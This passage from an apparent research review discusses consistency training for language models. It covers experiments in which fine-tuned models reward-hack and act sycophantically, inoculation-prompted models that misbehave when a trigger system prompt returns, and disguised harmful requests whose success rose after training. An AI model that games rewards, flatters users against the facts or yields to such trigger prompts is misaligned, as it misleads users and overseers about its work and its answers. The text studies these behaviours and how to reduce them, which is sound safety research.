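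The real scores were mostly close to this last case. The researchers sorted answers into ten groups by score, and the share of bad answers usually varied by less than 10 percentage points between groups. For reward hacking in one 70-billion-parameter model, the share ranged from 47% to 56%. Selecting answers by score could therefore change the share of bad answers in the training data by only a few percentage points.

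In reward hacking tests with Llama 3.1 8B, they also varied the number of answers to choose from. With only one answer, and so no selection, the three methods tested reduced reward hacking by 15% to 22%. With 16 answers, the reduction was only 7% to 10%. These percentages seem to be relative to a starting rate of 22.8%, which would make the largest reduction about 5 percentage points.

Africa and Mani conclude that the shift in training data probably matters more than the selection of answers. Even without selection, the second round of fine-tuning uses new prompts, and its answers differ somewhat in style from those that taught the model to misbehave. In a control experiment, they trained models on a single answer per prompt, generated by always taking the most likely next word. Reward hacking fell by 7.1 points and emergent misalignment by 0.8.

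The source of the training answers also mattered. Reward hacking fell further when the researchers replaced half of the answers with ones from an ordinary 8-billion-parameter Llama, but most of the reduction disappeared when the replacements came from a stronger 70-billion-parameter model.

The evidence for a data shift is indirect. A simpler possibility is that almost any further training might weaken a behaviour that a short round of fine-tuning has just added. A control group trained on unrelated instructions would test this, but the study doesn't include one.

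The control training barely changed sycophancy (−0.7 points), while four of the five methods that generate training answers raised it, so the rise needs a further explanation. The researchers think that scoring and revising answers contribute to it. However, self-rewarding raised sycophancy by 6 points even though it scores a single answer without choosing between several. In paired comparisons, only multi-view training differed significantly from the control (p = 0.042).

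Their broader explanation is that a sycophantic model does the same thing every time, so training it to agree with itself strengthens the habit, whereas reward hacks take many forms and are less likely to survive this training. As evidence, they found that the training answers of a small and a large model diverged about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. But the sycophancy prompts were all the same kind of arithmetic problem and the reward hacking tasks were much more varied, so the reward hacking answers would probably have diverged more anyway.

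The pattern also changed with model size. In the 70-billion-parameter models, reward hacking rose in all ten runs, by 23 points on average, while emergent misalignment fell in all ten. Africa and Mani suggest that larger models hack more coherently, which would make the behaviour more stable. With only two base models and one seed each, the result is tentative, but it is a reason for developers to test a method at the model size they plan to use.

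### Why other studies found less sycophancy

These results seem to contradict the experiments by Chua, Irpan, Han and their colleagues, in which consistency training made models less sycophantic. Africa and Mani attribute the difference to the starting models. Irpan and colleagues trained ordinary models, which usually answer well when the prompt contains no hint. The models in the new study were already sycophantic, at an average rate of 78%, so the answers they supplied as training targets were often sycophantic too.

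A comparison of two versions of Llama 3.1 8B fits this explanation. Averaged over the five methods that generate answers, consistency training raised sycophancy by 19.8 points in the base version. It had almost no effect (−0.2 points) on the Instruct version, which had been trained on human preferences before the researchers made it sycophantic.

The explanation works less well for bias-augmented and activation training, because their clean prompts are meant to leave out the user's opinion. In the paper's example, the clean prompt asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21. In the altered prompt, the user suggests 14 and asks whether that is right. Even a wrong answer to the clean prompt can hardly be sycophantic, because the prompt contains no opinion to agree with.

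Differences in training between the studies may matter more here. Africa and Mani's main text describes bias-augmented training as Chua and colleagues used it, with full clean answers as targets, but their appendix gives a different loss. That loss compares the model's next-token probabilities for the two prompts over the ending they share, and activation training compares hidden states over a similar stretch. The two arithmetic prompts end in different sentences, so if the comparison covers only the prompts, the shared ending contains little beyond formatting. Given this and the very low MMLU scores, Africa and Mani's study is weak evidence against Chua and colleagues' version of bias-augmented training.

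Consistency training still requires good answers to clean prompts. Africa and Mani recommend reducing sycophancy by other means before this training and repeating safety tests afterwards.

### Repairing misbehaviour that a prompt can trigger

When the clean answers are good, the same mechanism can repair a model. Gautam and Shah used it to fix a side effect of another safety method in *Sealing Conditional Misalignment in Inoculation Prompting with Consistency Training*.

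Inoculation prompting is a way to fine-tune a model on harmful data without making it harmful in general. During training, the developer adds a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) that describes the bad behaviour. The prompt might describe a model that gives risky advice about extreme sports but is otherwise helpful. The model learns to associate the behaviour with that prompt and behaves well without it. But the bad behaviour returns if someone restores the prompt or uses a similar one, which is called conditional misalignment.

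Gautam and Shah tested three inoculated models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The models were almost never misaligned without the system prompt. Gautam and Shah sampled about 200 answers from each model in this condition, then trained it to give the same answers with the prompt in place. On the extreme sports data, this cut the share of misaligned answers with the prompt from 29–40% to nearly zero. Training on 200 ordinary instructions instead reduced the share only partly, so the improvement did not come just from extra training.

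The repair also worked for paraphrases and indirect versions of the extreme sports prompt, with at most 3% of answers misaligned. A more hostile prompt, which told the models that they were malicious and evil, still produced misaligned answers 11% to 17% of the time. Before any of this fine-tuning, the models gave misaligned answers to that prompt 60% of the time.

A reader commenting on the work asked whether the training might teach a model to ignore all system prompts. One of the researchers replied that it might ignore instructions to give harmful advice. That may be what a developer wants, but the results don't show whether the models still followed harmless system prompts. The repaired models followed the "malicious" prompt much less than the original models did, which could be because they ignored harmful instructions or because they ignored system prompts in general.

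Training can also carry over to situations that need the opposite response. When Gautam and colleagues used output-level training to keep Gemma 3 27B calm after repeated rejections, the success rate of disguised harmful requests rose from 49% to 87%. The researchers suggest that the model had learned to keep cooperating under pressure, which is the wrong response to a harmful request. In other cases, the carry-over was useful. Training against disguised harmful requests reduced the effect of a user's hints by 58%, though it did not reduce the success of the requests themselves.

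### When a small change should change the answer

A model with excess invariance gives the same answer to inputs that need different ones. "Can I give ibuprofen to my six-year-old?" and "Can I give ibuprofen to my six-week-old?" differ by one word, but a model that treats them as paraphrases could give dangerous advice. Faulty training paraphrases, like the reworded question about *The Simpsons*, could encourage this mistake. Correct paraphrases could too, if the model learns from them that small differences in wording never matter.

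In one borderline case from Africa and Mani's data, the user asks in the clean prompt what to do with a small emergency fund, and the altered version adds that the user is willing to take significant risks for higher returns. The training teaches the model to respond as if the user had not said this. The added sentence was meant as a trigger for reckless advice, but a good financial adviser would take it into account.

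The invariance rule in *Position* does not prevent such errors. It penalises different answers only when the inputs are equivalent, so it does not penalise a model that gives the same advice about both children. An equivariance rule could, but someone would have to specify which changes to the input matter and how the answer should change.

A test for lost sensitivity could use sets of three questions: an original, a paraphrase with the same answer, and a near miss with a small edit that changes the answer. Researchers would measure how often the model gives the same answer to the original and the paraphrase, and how often it answers both the original and the near miss correctly. Checking only whether the answer changes on the near miss would not be enough, since a model that guesses on yes-or-no questions would change its answer half the time. If training raised agreement on paraphrases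 from 80% to 95% but lowered the share of original and near-miss pairs answered correctly from 75% to 60%, the model would have become more consistent partly by ignoring details that matter.

None of the studies of paraphrase training appears to have run this test before and after training. Accuracy on an ordinary benchmark is a poor substitute, because such benchmarks include near misses for few of their questions.

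The closest evidence comes from other kinds of consistency training. Irpan and colleagues used harmless requests to check for excessive refusals. This measures one kind of sensitivity, but the requests had no matching harmful versions, and the test recorded only whether the model refused. Irpan and colleagues warn that their models might have learned to ignore too much, and that their tests could have missed it. Chua and colleagues found a clearer loss on tasks where the model had to repeat a user's mistakes. The X-ray models that answered without looking at the image show a more serious loss.

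Training could also include near misses. CoIN already pushes apart prompts that share an instruction but need different answers, and Uscidda and colleagues reward a model for reversing its answer when a picture is flipped. A similar method for paraphrases would train on near misses with their own correct answers, which would require more labels than a loss that rewards only agreement.

### When variation is useful

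Even when two inputs mean the same thing, identical answers are not always best. Novikova and colleagues argue that some inconsistency can make a model more creative and more responsive to different users. It can also encourage people to check what they read and help developers find where a model needs work.

The argument about creativity applies mainly to variation between samples. Someone who asks for ten names for a café wants ten different names, but has no reason to want better names after writing "suggest" than after writing "propose". Training could in principle give both wordings the same range of answers without making every answer the same. Many of the methods instead train on a single target answer or reward similar text.

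Adapting to the user is useful when the wording carries relevant information. A question in technical language may call for a technical answer, and a child's question for a simpler one. A consistency score would count this adaptation as an error if it compared style and detail as well as the main claim.

Most users ask a question once, so they have no sign when another wording would have produced a different answer. A person or program that asks it in several wordings can use disagreement between the answers as a warning that the model is unsure. Consistency training can remove this warning without removing the error. For example, the Flip-Flop method made Qwen2.5-3B much more consistent on the hardest part of ANLI but only slightly more accurate. A developer who relies on disagreement to detect uncertain answers would therefore need to check, after training, that the remaining disagreements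 still predict mistakes.
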